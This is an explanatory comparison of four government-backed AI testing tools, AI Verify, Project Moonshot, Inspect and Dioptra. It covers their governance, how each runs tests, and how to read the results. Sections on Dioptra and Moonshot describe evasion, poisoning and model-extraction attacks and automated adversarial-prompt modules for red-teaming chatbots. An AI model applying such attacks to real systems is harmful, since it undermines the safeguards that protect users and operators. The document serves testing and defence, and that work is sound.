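# AI Verify, Project Moonshot, Inspect and Dioptra: four government-backed AI testing tools compared

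## Who makes the four tools, and for whom

AI Verify, Project Moonshot, Inspect and Dioptra are free, open-source programs for testing artificial intelligence, all made by public bodies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and promotes the country's digital economy, made AI Verify and Moonshot. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made Inspect, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, made Dioptra. The tools were designed for different systems and different users, so they overlap less than they might appear to.

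Each of the four tools is a testing framework, which is software that feeds test inputs to an AI system, records what the system does, scores the results and reports them. Suppose a tourist office wants to know how far to trust its new chatbot on local food. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes a true-or-false item that describes nasi lemak as an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The correct answer is false, because the dish is Malay. An employee could type that item in and read the reply, but it would be tedious to do this for two thousand questions on three rival chatbots, and again after every update. A testing framework sends the questions, stores the replies, checks them against an answer key and prints the percentage that each chatbot got right.

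The two thousand questions and their key make up a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A simple program can score true-or-false replies. Longer replies are harder to score, and testers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output. The tourist office might also use red-teaming, in which people or software deliberately try to make a system misbehave, for example by coaxing the chatbot into disclosing another visitor's booking. Test inputs can't reveal some things, such as whether the office has a written policy on telling visitors that they are talking to a machine. That requires a process check, a documented question about how an organisation builds and manages an AI system, which the organisation answers with evidence (here, the policy).

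The tools also differ in the kind of system they test. A predictive model, such as an image classifier or a credit scorer, outputs a label or a number. A language model (LLM) takes and produces text, and may also call tools such as a search engine. An application, such as the tourist office's chatbot, is a product built on a model with its own instructions, data and filters, so a model that does well alone can still do badly inside the product. An agent is a language model set up to use tools to carry out a task over many steps. AI Verify's software tests and Dioptra both started with predictive models. Moonshot is for applications built on language models, and Inspect is mainly for the models themselves and for agents.

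Project Moonshot, incidentally, has no connection with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

### Release dates, and the claim to be first

Dioptra is the oldest of the four. NIST's records include a 2021 user guide, *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*, by Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues. A NIST spokesperson said in SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* that open-source development began in 2022 and that Dioptra stayed in an alpha "pre-release" state until version 1.0.0 came out on 26 July 2024. NIST's site gives the same release date.

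AI Verify came next. IMDA and Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission launched it as a pilot on 25 May 2022, and the code went onto the software-sharing site GitHub on 7 June 2023, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation, which now looks after the tool, the same day the code went onto GitHub. Inspect followed on 10 May 2024, and Moonshot arrived as an open beta on 31 May 2024, the date on IMDA's *Project Moonshot* (2024).

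These dates show that a claim in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) is wrong if taken literally. The announcement says that no state-backed body had previously led the development of an AI safety testing platform and released it for wider use. But anyone could download AI Verify eleven months earlier, and a US federal agency had been developing Dioptra in the open since 2022.

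The claim does hold if "AI safety" means the dangerous capabilities of advanced language models, which is roughly how the UK institute used the phrase. In that narrower sense, Inspect was first by three weeks. Safety is one of the eleven principles in AI Verify's framework, but the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit could not test generative AI or language models, and NIST built the early Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), on a European Commission site, soon dropped the qualification and called Inspect the first open-source AI evaluation tool of any kind. It also dates the launch to April 2024, perhaps because early versions were already on the public package index by then. The release history in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271*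 (2026) begins on 3 April.

Singapore had made a similar claim two years earlier. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) specified an AI *governance* testing framework and toolkit. That claim is easier to defend, because Dioptra has no process checks on how an organisation runs its AI.

### Owners, contributors and licences

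| Tool | Owner | Who decides what goes in | Outside contributors | Licence | Stated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | AI Verify Foundation, owned by IMDA | The Foundation, guided by its premier members | Companies such as DBS Bank, Google and Singapore Airlines | Apache 2.0 | Application owners and developers, compliance teams, auditors |
| Project Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation, owned by IMDA | The Foundation, guided by its premier members | DataRobot, Singtel, MLCommons and others | Apache 2.0 | Application developers, compliance teams, system owners |
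| Inspect | UK AISI | UK AISI and the project's maintainers | Most of some 240 contributors, among them other institutes and AI labs | MIT | Evaluators of advanced models in government, research and AI companies |
| Dioptra | NIST | NIST, with feedback from users | NIST contractors | CC BY 4.0 where NIST holds copyright | Researchers, and people who assess models as developers, buyers or auditors |

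The licences differ little in practice, since each lets anyone use, change and sell the software on light conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. Dioptra's is unusual because, under US law, federal employees' work has no domestic copyright. NIST's *Dioptra* package page explains that the Creative Commons licence therefore covers only the rights NIST does hold, such as those in contractors' code and possible rights abroad.

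Singapore's AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company, and its *About the Foundation* states that IMDA wholly owns it. Readers could easily mistake it for an industry consortium because its members include well-known technology companies and it describes its mission as creating a neutral platform for collaboration.

Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one person to a Governing Committee, which advises on strategy and sets the direction of the product roadmap. Each appointee has one vote, and decisions at a meeting need two-thirds of the appointees present and a majority of the votes. Proceedings are confidential by default. General members, who made up most of the Foundation's 120-odd members by May 2024, have no seat by right. There are now nine premier members: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro, Salesforce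 and IMDA. PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023) gives seven at the launch, including Aicadium, the AI arm of the state investor Temasek, which is no longer on the list.

So IMDA has one of the nine votes, and several of the others belong to companies that sell the kind of model the tools test. However, according to a footnote in the charter, premier and general members are not legally members of the company and have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to members. They can steer the software's development, but IMDA owns the organisation that publishes it and would presumably prevail in a serious disagreement.

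Companies also shaped the tools from outside the committee. Ten firms and agencies had tested AI Verify or commented on it by the time of the pilot. In April 2025 the AI Verify Foundation merged Veritas, the testing toolkit of Singapore's financial regulator, into AI Verify so that banks could meet the regulator's requirements with the same software. Moonshot's design partners included the hospital group Thomson Medical and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Foundation maintains both AI Verify and Moonshot, which its product page still labels a beta.

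Inspect has a looser structure, built around one engineer and the institute that hired him. The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test new kinds of AI, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. J.J. Allaire, who had earlier worked on the RStudio and Quarto software for data analysts, joined the staff in 2024. In his *Case study* (2024), written for the trade body OpenUK, Allaire describes himself as the staff engineer leading Inspect's development, and says the institute chose an open licence to build trust and draw in other organisations. He co-founded a US nonprofit, Meridian Research Labs, in 2025, according to the biographical article *Joseph J. Allaire*.

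The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) most likely owns Inspect and shares the daily work with Meridian Labs. The package index still lists UK AISI as the author, and the code sits in a UK government account on GitHub. But IT Brief New Zealand reports that Meridian Labs "already hosts" Inspect, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* credits Allaire as Inspect's creator and Meridian's founder. Maintaining Inspect takes a lot of work, and the maintainers released three versions on 25 and 26 September 2026 alone. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the London nonprofit Generality Labs maintains Inspect Evals, the companion library of ready-made tests, and now accepts code only from contributors it has approved beforehand.

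Dioptra came from NIST's cybersecurity work. OECD's *Dioptra*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, credits the testbed to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that writes practical security guidance. The NCCoE wanted a way to compare attacks on machine-learning models, and defences against them, under different conditions. NIST employees and contractors wrote the code, and NIST still maintains it. The current release is version 1.1.0. The centre's remaining role is mostly guidance, and NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists Dioptra among its projects with the status "Preparing Draft".

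Dioptra is separate from the American counterpart of UK AISI; it is older and has a different purpose. That counterpart is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models on the day Dioptra 1.0.0 came out, which probably encouraged people to assume that Dioptra belonged to it and was the American equivalent of Inspect. CAISI's personal link is with Inspect, through Allaire, who is a visiting researcher at CAISI.

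### What a result is for

In Singapore, the end product is usually a report that a company shows to someone else. A bank might run AI Verify on its credit model, give the report to its management, its business partners or an auditor, and use it internally to find gaps. According to the ministry's 2022 release, the toolkit checks a developer's own claims about a system, but sets no ethical standard and does not guarantee that the system is safe or free of bias. The primer describes this as "no pass or fail". The closest thing to an official mark is the name "AI Verify Report", which AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* reserves for unaltered reports that the toolkit generated under the framework. This rule protects the document from tampering but does not imply that the results are good. Moonshot's results serve a similar purpose for language-model applications, before and after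 launch.

UK AISI is the main intended reader of many Inspect results. It runs many of its evaluations of frontier models (the most advanced ones) on Inspect. According to Allaire, the risks the institute tests for are cyberattack, chemical and biological misuse, and the autonomy of AI systems. Inspect produces a score with detailed logs, which the institute can use to compare models and inform government. A company's compliance officer would get little from these results without a specialist's help.

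The American use is closer to product testing. NIST presents Dioptra as support for the "Measure" function of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling AI risks. It says developers can use Dioptra to test their own models, buyers to test a model before acquiring it, and auditors to test someone else's. NIST's launch announcement, quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models*, mentions government agencies and smaller businesses that want to check AI developers' claims about performance. A typical result is how many points of accuracy a model loses under a given attack, and the user decides whether that loss is acceptable.

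None of the four tools issues a certificate, but Singapore has started to certify AI testers. On 18 May 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the AI Verify Foundation runs. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the Foundation reasoned that companies looking for an outside tester had no agreed definition of a competent one. The Foundation already had some experience of this market from an earlier trial scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Roy Choudhury's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the sandbox had put 30 applications from 14 sectors through testing since February 2025.

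Applicants must show technical skill, a track record, sound finances, enough staff and capacity to do the work, and a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts twelve months, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Assessors check the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for language-model applications, but the published criteria do not require a firm to use Moonshot. Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five firms on 14 October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

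Accreditation covers less than a buyer might assume. Ng stressed, in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), that a firm earns recognition for specific kinds of testing, not for every type of AI system. The Foundation adds that accreditation does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe. Resaro's accreditation also raises a question of independence, because the company is a premier member of the Foundation and has a vote on its Governing Committee. The charter does not list accreditation among the committee's duties, so Resaro may have had no influence over its own assessment. Still, a scheme meant to establish trust in testers would benefit from explaining how it keeps accreditation separate from governance.

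## Testing predictive models with AI Verify and Dioptra

AI Verify consists of a document and a program. The document, *AI Verify Testing Framework*, is a long list of process checks for an organisation that builds or runs an AI system. The program, the AI Verify toolkit, runs software tests on a predictive model, stores the organisation's answers to the process checks, and puts the test results and answers into one report.

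The checks come under eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. The toolkit has technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, and uses process checks for the other eight.

Every check has a desired outcome, a process and evidence. In the first transparency check, the desired outcome is that the people a system affects know its purpose and limits. The process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy itself. The organisation ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. The AI Verify Foundation leaves some judgements to the organisation even where a check involves measurement. In one reproducibility check, for example, the organisation runs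 the same input through the model several times and sees whether the outputs stay within limits the system's owner has chosen.

The AI Verify Foundation's website lists 106 checks, 17 of them on safety and one on explainability. The toolkit tracks 85 "testable criteria", perhaps because it follows an earlier edition of the document.

### AI Verify's technical tests

A fairness test compares a model's mistakes across groups of people. Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly rejects 10% of the men who would have repaid a loan and 18% of the women who would have. The test result is the 8-point gap between these false negative rates. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists eight such measures, in four pairs. The rates in each pair add up to 100%, so the gap between groups is the same size for both. For example, a model that wrongly rejects 10% of good borrowers correctly accepts the other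 90%.

The measures can also conflict. Suppose a model accepts 90% of good borrowers and 20% of bad ones in two groups of 1,000 applicants, one with 800 good borrowers and the other with 500. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but about 95% of the people it accepts from the first will repay, against 82% from the second. The groups therefore differ in positive predictive value (the share of acceptances that turn out right). Testing can't settle which measure the bank should prioritize, so the bank has to choose, and readers of its report should check which one it chose. The tests from Veritas, the financial regulator's toolkit, help a little by showing how accuracy and fairness trade off as the bank moves its cut-off score.

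The explainability tests estimate how much each feature, such as income or age, affects the predictions. One uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result fairly among players, with the features as players and the prediction as the result. Another, the partial dependence plot, varies one feature and averages the predictions over the other features, which can create impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Accumulated local effects reduce this problem by adding up changes in the prediction over small intervals of a feature, where the combinations stay realistic.

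To test robustness, the toolkit alters the test data and compares the model's accuracy before and after. On tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan records), it uses a boundary attack, which searches for small changes that flip the model's answer. On images, it applies corruptions such as blur. The Foundation lists the fairness and explainability methods as tabular, so the corruption test is the main test for an image classifier.

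### A run of the toolkit

Users usually start a run by designing the report, either by picking a template or by arranging charts on a blank page. AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that this choice determines which tests to run and which checks to answer. In version 2.0, users can also start from the tests or the checks.

Next the user supplies the model and the test data. The toolkit handles classifiers with two or more classes and regression models, which predict a number. AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* gives three ways to connect one:

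- Upload a model file from a common library such as scikit-learn, TensorFlow, PyTorch or XGBoost (tabular data only).
- Upload a pipeline, which is the model together with the code that prepares its data (tabular data or images).
- Connect through an API, the interface by which one program calls another (tabular data only).

The tests treat the model as a black box, feeding in data and examining the output. The AI Verify Foundation recommends 100 test data points, presumably to keep running times down, but such a small sample gives imprecise results. If a model gets 90 out of 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%, and a fairness figure for a subgroup of 20 people would be even less precise.

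Meanwhile a compliance officer can work through the process checks. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* advertises that developers and compliance teams can work separately, and that the toolkit then combines their results into the full report. The fixed list of formats is less convenient for people who want to use the tests in their own software. A Dutch government project considered doing this, and MinBZK's *AI Verify technical tests* lists as a drawback that the project would depend on AI Verify for the models and data formats it could handle.

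AI Verify's technical tests still cover only predictive models, but its process checks now cover generative AI too. On 29 May 2025 the Foundation released a revised set that labels each check as applying to traditional AI, generative AI or both. For example, the check on telling users that they are dealing with a machine applies to generative AI, and the check on tracing a result back to the model's source code applies to traditional AI. IMDA offers the generative version as a separate web application, which complements the technical tests in Moonshot.

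### Attacks and defences in Dioptra

AI Verify's image test shows how a model copes with bad luck, such as a blurred photo. Dioptra is for finding out how a model copes with an opponent. Take an insurer that uses an image classifier to decide whether a photo shows a damaged car. NIST's *Motivation*, the part of Dioptra's documentation that sets out its purpose, describes three broad kinds of attack, all of which could affect the insurer:

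- **Evasion** means altering an input so that the model gets it wrong. A fraudster might add faint noise to a photo of an intact car, too slight for a claims handler to notice, or stick a printed patch on the car itself.
- **Poisoning** means altering the training data so that the model learns false associations. The insurer is exposed to this if it retrains its classifier on photos that customers send in.
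- **Privacy or oracle attacks** aim to reverse-engineer the model. An attacker might learn details of the training photos, or enough about the model's parameters to copy it.

Researchers have developed many defences. Some change the model's training, and others clean up each input before it reaches the model. Other researchers then find attacks that beat these defences.

Results are hard to generalise because a defence that works well for one model against one attack may fail with another model or attack. An insurer that wants to compare three models, four attacks and five defences has 60 combinations to test, or 120 with a second set of photos. Adding baseline cases with no attack or no defence brings the total for one set of photos to 90. If the insurer's staff wrote a new script for each combination, small differences in how the scripts prepared the photos could easily hide the differences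 between the models, attacks and defences.

Dioptra users write each piece of a test once and swap it in and out. According to NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, the user writes Python functions that each do one job, such as loading photos, training a model, generating attacked photos or measuring accuracy. The user registers these functions in a container called a plugin. An entrypoint then specifies which functions run and in what order, with blanks for settings such as the dataset or the strength of the attack. The user attaches the entrypoint to an experiment, fills in the blanks and submits the result as a job.

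The job waits in a queue until a worker, a software container with the right packages installed, runs it. Dioptra checks that the pieces fit together and flags any mismatch, such as text where a function expects a table. NIST's *Entrypoints* explains that one job can use the files from another, so the insurer can train a model once and then attack it in many jobs. Dioptra records each job's metrics and saved files, along with snapshots of the components, so that someone else can repeat the experiment.

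This flexibility leaves the user with more to do. AI Verify's users choose from existing tests, whereas Dioptra's users need to write or import Python code for an attack. They may also need powerful hardware. Dioptra runs on a laptop, but SC Media reported that its official test machine was a server with four graphics processors.

### One classifier in both tools

Suppose the insurer puts its classifier through both tools. All the figures in this example are invented.

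In AI Verify, the insurer uploads its pipeline with 1,000 labelled photos. The classifier gets 94% right, and 86% after the toolkit blurs the photos. The insurer answers "Yes" to 70 of the 85 criteria, "No" to nine and "N/A" to six. One "No" concerns a plan for telling customers about incidents. A manager or business partner can learn from the report that blurring the photos lowered accuracy by 8 points and that the insurer still has to write the plan. The report doesn't cover fraudsters who tamper with photos unless the insurer mentions them in its answers.

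In Dioptra, the insurer runs one evasion attack against the classifier with no defence and then with each of two defences.

| Set-up (invented figures) | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy on attacked photos |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94% | 31% |
| Compress each photo before classifying it | 92% | 58% |
| Retrain the classifier on attacked photos | 89% | 71% |

The attack lowers the classifier's accuracy by 63 points. Compression restores 27 of them and retraining restores 40, but retraining loses 5 points on ordinary photos. With these figures, the insurer would make the fewest mistakes with no defence if fraudsters have altered fewer than about 7% of photos, with compression between 7% and 19%, and with retraining above that. If a fraudulent payout costs more than a wrongly refused claim, a defence becomes worthwhile at a lower rate of tampering.

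I would be wary of the 58% in a real case like this, because fraudsters who learn of the compression may design noise that survives it. The insurer should run another job with that kind of attack before relying on the defence.

### How the tools relate to NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "Map" covers the setting in which a system operates and who it could affect, "Measure" covers assessing and tracking risks, and "Manage" covers what the organisation does about them. Dioptra supports "Measure", so the insurer could use the table above as evidence under that function. The table doesn't show who at the company is responsible for fraud risk, information that belongs under "Govern".

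AI Verify has checks relevant to all four functions of NIST's framework. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk, a table that matches the framework's categories with AI Verify's checks. NIST (2023) lists items from all eleven AI Verify principles under the category on evaluating systems for trustworthy characteristics.

A company that has completed AI Verify can use the crosswalk to find which of its answers and documents also bear on NIST's framework, and avoid repeating work. It can't conclude that it has satisfied the framework. *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, stresses that the matches are not one-to-one. It also explains that the crosswalk leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no test software to match them with. The tests can still help with some of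 NIST's suggested actions, such as comparing error rates across groups.

A second crosswalk, published in May 2025, maps AI Verify to NIST's guidance on generative AI. It is more detailed than the first, which makes it easier to see how loose the matching is. NIST (2025) matches one accountability check, number 9.10.1, with 19 suggested actions. A "Yes" on that check can hardly show that a company has taken all 19. Neither crosswalk provides a way to convert an AI Verify result into a Dioptra result, or the reverse.

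### Limits of the current releases

The current version of AI Verify's toolkit, 2.0, added the Veritas tests and better support for image models. Its process checks still rely on the organisation's own answers. The toolkit can store the insurer's "Yes" and its description of the evidence, but it can't check whether staff follow the policy. An outside auditor could check that, but AI Verify allows outside assessment without requiring it.

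According to Best of AI's *NIST releases a tool for testing AI model risk*, a summary of TechCrunch's 2024 coverage, Dioptra worked only on models that users could download, not on those behind an API, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. This was Dioptra's best-known limit, but in version 1.1.0, the current release, it looks more like a missing feature than a fixed barrier. Dioptra runs Python code supplied by the user, and that code can call a provider's API, so a capable user could probably test how a hosted model responds to altered inputs. They still couldn't run the many attacks that require the training data or the model's internal parameters.

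Dioptra can also test language models if the user supplies the tests. NIST's *Create a Custom Worker Container* uses a language-processing worker as its example and shows how to add TextAttack, a package for attacking text models. But the standard workers come with general machine-learning libraries, and the contents list of NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* includes no guide to language models. Moonshot and Inspect both offer far more ready-made tools for testing chatbots.

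Version 1.1.0 also lacks access controls. Users log in, but NIST's *Dioptra Components* lists only one group, "public", so a buyer testing rival suppliers' models should probably give each supplier a separate installation.

NIST's other work on AI testing has moved faster than Dioptra. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST had announced a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its new catalogue of attacks for comment. The draft concentrates on AI agents, while the motivating example in Dioptra's documentation is still an attack on predictive AI.

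## Testing language models with Moonshot and Inspect

Moonshot is easier to start with than Inspect because a compliance officer can run a ready-made test of a chatbot from its web interface. Inspect's users mostly work in Python and can set up almost any test they can program, including ones in which a model works on a computer for hours.

### A run in Moonshot

To use Moonshot, the tourist office would first connect its chatbot through an endpoint, an address where a program can send a question and get a reply. The office could connect the language model alone, but it would test the whole chatbot because that is what visitors will use.

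The office then chooses a test. Moonshot's basic unit is the recipe. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot*, a recipe has a dataset of inputs and target answers, a metric for scoring the replies, and a grading scale that turns the score into a letter grade. It can also have a prompt template, which is text placed around every input, such as "Answer true or false". A cookbook is a collection of recipes that run together.

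AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes how to run the "Data Disclosure" cookbook, which tests whether an application reveals sensitive information. The user selects the endpoint, enters the key that lets Moonshot use it, and picks the cookbook. This test needs an LLM judge, so the user also enters a key for the judge, GPT-4o in this case. Then the user names the run, chooses how many prompts to send, and clicks "Run".

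After the tests, the user can download a report with charts and a grade from A to E, or a data file with every prompt, reply and evaluation. The Foundation suggests using the grades to compare applications or versions, and advises users to judge for themselves what is acceptable. The tourist office should open the data file even if the chatbot gets an A, because one of the few failed replies might contain a visitor's passport number.

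The ready-made tests vary a lot in size and relevance. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists two tests of factual accuracy. One has 276 questions about Singapore, on topics such as transport and public housing, which suits a tourist office fairly well. The other is MMLU, a well-known benchmark with 17,487 questions in 57 subjects, including law and mathematics. A chatbot that declines to do algebra would score poorly on MMLU even if it worked as the office intended. Neither test covers the office's own opening hours and ticket prices, so the office would have to write a recipe for those.

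The cookbooks also specify which models grade the responses. Most of the tests for undesirable content use Llama Guard 2, a small safety classifier from Meta, and the tests for data disclosure and adversarial prompts use GPT-4o. Both date from 2024, so an office testing a recent chatbot will probably be using a weaker model to grade a stronger one.

Moonshot also has tools for red-teaming. Testers can type prompts themselves or use an attack module, which takes a starting prompt, generates a preset number of adversarial versions and sends them to the application. Some modules alter the wording with a fixed algorithm, and others use a second language model to write the new versions. A successful attack is good evidence of a weakness, but an unsuccessful session is much weaker evidence of safety, since another starting prompt or module might have worked.

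To save teams from clicking through these screens after every update, IMDA also offers a version of Moonshot for CI/CD pipelines, the automated steps that many software teams use to test and release each new version of a program. The team installs it as one package, and a single command runs any combination of tests, either on a schedule or whenever the application changes. IMDA describes this version as generally available, unlike the version with the web interface, which is in beta. The team can also use the result files to generate a summary report under AI Verify's framework, which is easier for compliance staff to read than raw data.

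### A run in Inspect

An Inspect test is a task with a dataset, a solver and a scorer. As in Moonshot, the dataset is a table of inputs and targets. The solver produces an answer to each input, and the scorer grades each answer.

The simplest solver sends the input to the model and collects the reply, but users can also chain several solvers together. One example in the documentation uses short stories in which people move objects, followed by questions such as where a character will look for a sweater. The first solver tells the model to reason step by step, the second gets an answer, and the third has the model criticise and improve that answer. The choice of solvers can change the score, so two Inspect scores for the same dataset are only comparable if the testers used the same chain.

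Scorers can look for an exact piece of text, check a multiple-choice letter or use an LLM judge. By default, the model under test is also the judge, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*. This is convenient for a first try but a poor choice for a serious test, because a model that misunderstands a question may also misjudge its own answer. The user can choose another judge with one extra setting.

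The tester then starts the test with a single command that specifies the task and the model. Inspect supports models from more than 20 providers and models on the tester's own machine. To compare two models, the tester runs the same task twice and changes only the model's name.

Inspect differs most from Moonshot in its support for agents. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, an agent has to find text (the flag) hidden on a computer. The model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it submits an answer. Its tools might include a command line, a Python interpreter and web search. The example in the documentation allows three attempts and 30 messages, and testers can also limit time, cost or tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Tighter limits tend to lower the score, so anyone quoting a result should include the limits. Testers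 can also replace Inspect's own agent with a finished product such as Claude Code, or have a person attempt the same task for comparison.

An agent that can run commands could delete files or install something harmful, so Inspect can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment created only for the test. The sandbox is often a software container on the tester's machine, but Inspect also supports larger systems for running many sandboxes at once. The tester decides what the sandbox contains and what it can access. The tester can also require approval for the agent's tool calls, either from a person or under a fixed policy.

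Inspect saves a detailed log of each run, which the tester can browse in a viewer. For a capture-the-flag task, the log shows the commands the agent tried and their output. This can help the tester spot failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as when the sandbox lacked a program the agent needed.

Inspect Evals has over 200 ready-made tasks, so testers don't have to write their own. Most are implementations of popular benchmarks, and they include a full version of the capture-the-flag test. The library also makes it easier for different teams to run a benchmark in the same way, though they still need to use the same test version, settings and judge.

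### Reading long transcripts with Transect

Logs become hard to use when agents work for days. On 7 October 2026, UK AISI released Transect, an open-source program that helps reviewers navigate long transcripts. It extends Inspect Scout, a tool for searching and classifying transcripts.

Transect puts everything in a run on one timeline, with one step for each output from the agent. It takes some information directly from the record, such as token counts and messages from a human operator. LLM judges supply the rest by labelling what the agent was doing at each stage, in categories the user defines. Each label links to the passage it is based on, so a reviewer can check it.

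*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the program on one agent's attempt to write a machine-learning paper. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, had a research brief and could ask a human operator for help with practical problems. It delegated work to 79 sub-agents and generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. That is very roughly ten million words, far more than anyone would read to check one test. Transect's timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses, which a grade for the finished paper wouldn't have revealed. This was only one run, so the finding can't support general claims about the model's ability to do research.

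The labels can also be wrong. Users can run the same judge several times or use several judges, and Transect reports how closely the labels agree. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't make a label correct, and that checking whether it is correct usually takes a human expert. The labels for sub-agents need particular care because they describe what the main agent asked each sub-agent to do, which may differ from what the sub-agent did.

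### One refusal test in both tools

Suppose a tester runs the same test in Moonshot and Inspect, sending a model ten requests for help with crimes, and the model refuses eight.

In Moonshot, the metric gives 80%, and the grading scale converts this to a letter. If the recipe sets an A at 80% or more and a B at 60% to 79%, the model gets an A. With one fewer refusal, it would have got a B. It would also have got a B with eight refusals if the recipe had required 90% for an A. A manager can read the letter at a glance but needs to know the scale to interpret it.

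Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.80 (the share of the ten prompts refused) with a standard error of about 0.13, calculated as √(0.8 × 0.2 / 9). The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary if the tester drew ten new prompts from the same pool, which makes the result more useful to a researcher who wants to compare models. If a second model refuses six of the ten, the gap between the models is 0.20, but the standard error of that gap is about 0.21 (treating the two sets of replies as independent), so the tester can't say which model refuses more often.

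Ten prompts are too few to estimate a model's refusal rate precisely. Eight refusals out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. A model that refuses 60% of such requests would refuse eight or more in one test in six, while a model that refuses 95% would refuse eight or fewer in about one test in twelve.

Adding prompts reduces the standard error slowly. At the same refusal rate, it falls to about 0.04 with 100 prompts and 0.02 with 400. Moonshot's four ready-made tests on specialised advice (financial, medical, legal and electoral) have only 25 prompts each, which would give a standard error of about 0.08 for a score of 80%. Repeating the same ten prompts would measure how consistent the model is on those prompts, but not how it handles others.

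The standard error also doesn't account for a badly designed test. The ten prompts might be much easier to refuse than the requests criminals make, or the judge might count a vague but helpful reply as a refusal. A model that refused everything, including a question about museum tickets, would score 100%, so the tester should add some harmless prompts. The tester should also read the two failed replies, in Moonshot's data file or Inspect's log, to see whether the model gave usable instructions for a serious crime or only the plot of a heist film.

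### Which tool suits which tester

| | Moonshot | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Usual way to run a test | Web interface | Python code and typed commands |
| Usual system under test | An application | A model or an agent |
| Starting point | Cookbooks for common risks | A task from the library, or one the user writes |
| Default judge, where a test needs one | The model specified by the recipe | The model under test |
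| Main result | A grade from A to E, with a report | A score with a standard error, and a log |

Users can depart from these defaults. Moonshot also works from the command line or from Python, and it can test a bare model. An Inspect user could write a connection to an application. But most people probably keep to the defaults. The tourist office could get a first result from Moonshot without a programmer, once somebody had connected the chatbot. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model can break into a computer network would find little in Moonshot's cookbooks and would be better off with Inspect.

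### Singapore's starter kits

Moonshot's guided tests come from IMDA's starter kit for applications, a set of voluntary guidelines that reached version 1.0 in January 2026. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) says the kit draws mainly on feedback from more than 60 companies in a public consultation and on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, in which companies had their applications tested in practice. The pilot matched 17 companies that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

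The Foundation ran the pilot because most work on AI testing dealt with the safety of the underlying models, while the reliability of finished applications got less attention. More can go wrong in an application, because it connects a model to a company's data and other systems. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use. A hospital can tolerate fewer mistakes in a clinical tool than a shop can in a customer service chatbot.

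Moonshot has one cookbook for each of four risks in the kit: hallucination (false statements), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The cookbooks cover only part of the kit, and the AI Verify Foundation is adding the recommended tests gradually. The foundation advises people to read the kit alongside the cookbooks, since the kit explains how to choose tests and interpret results.

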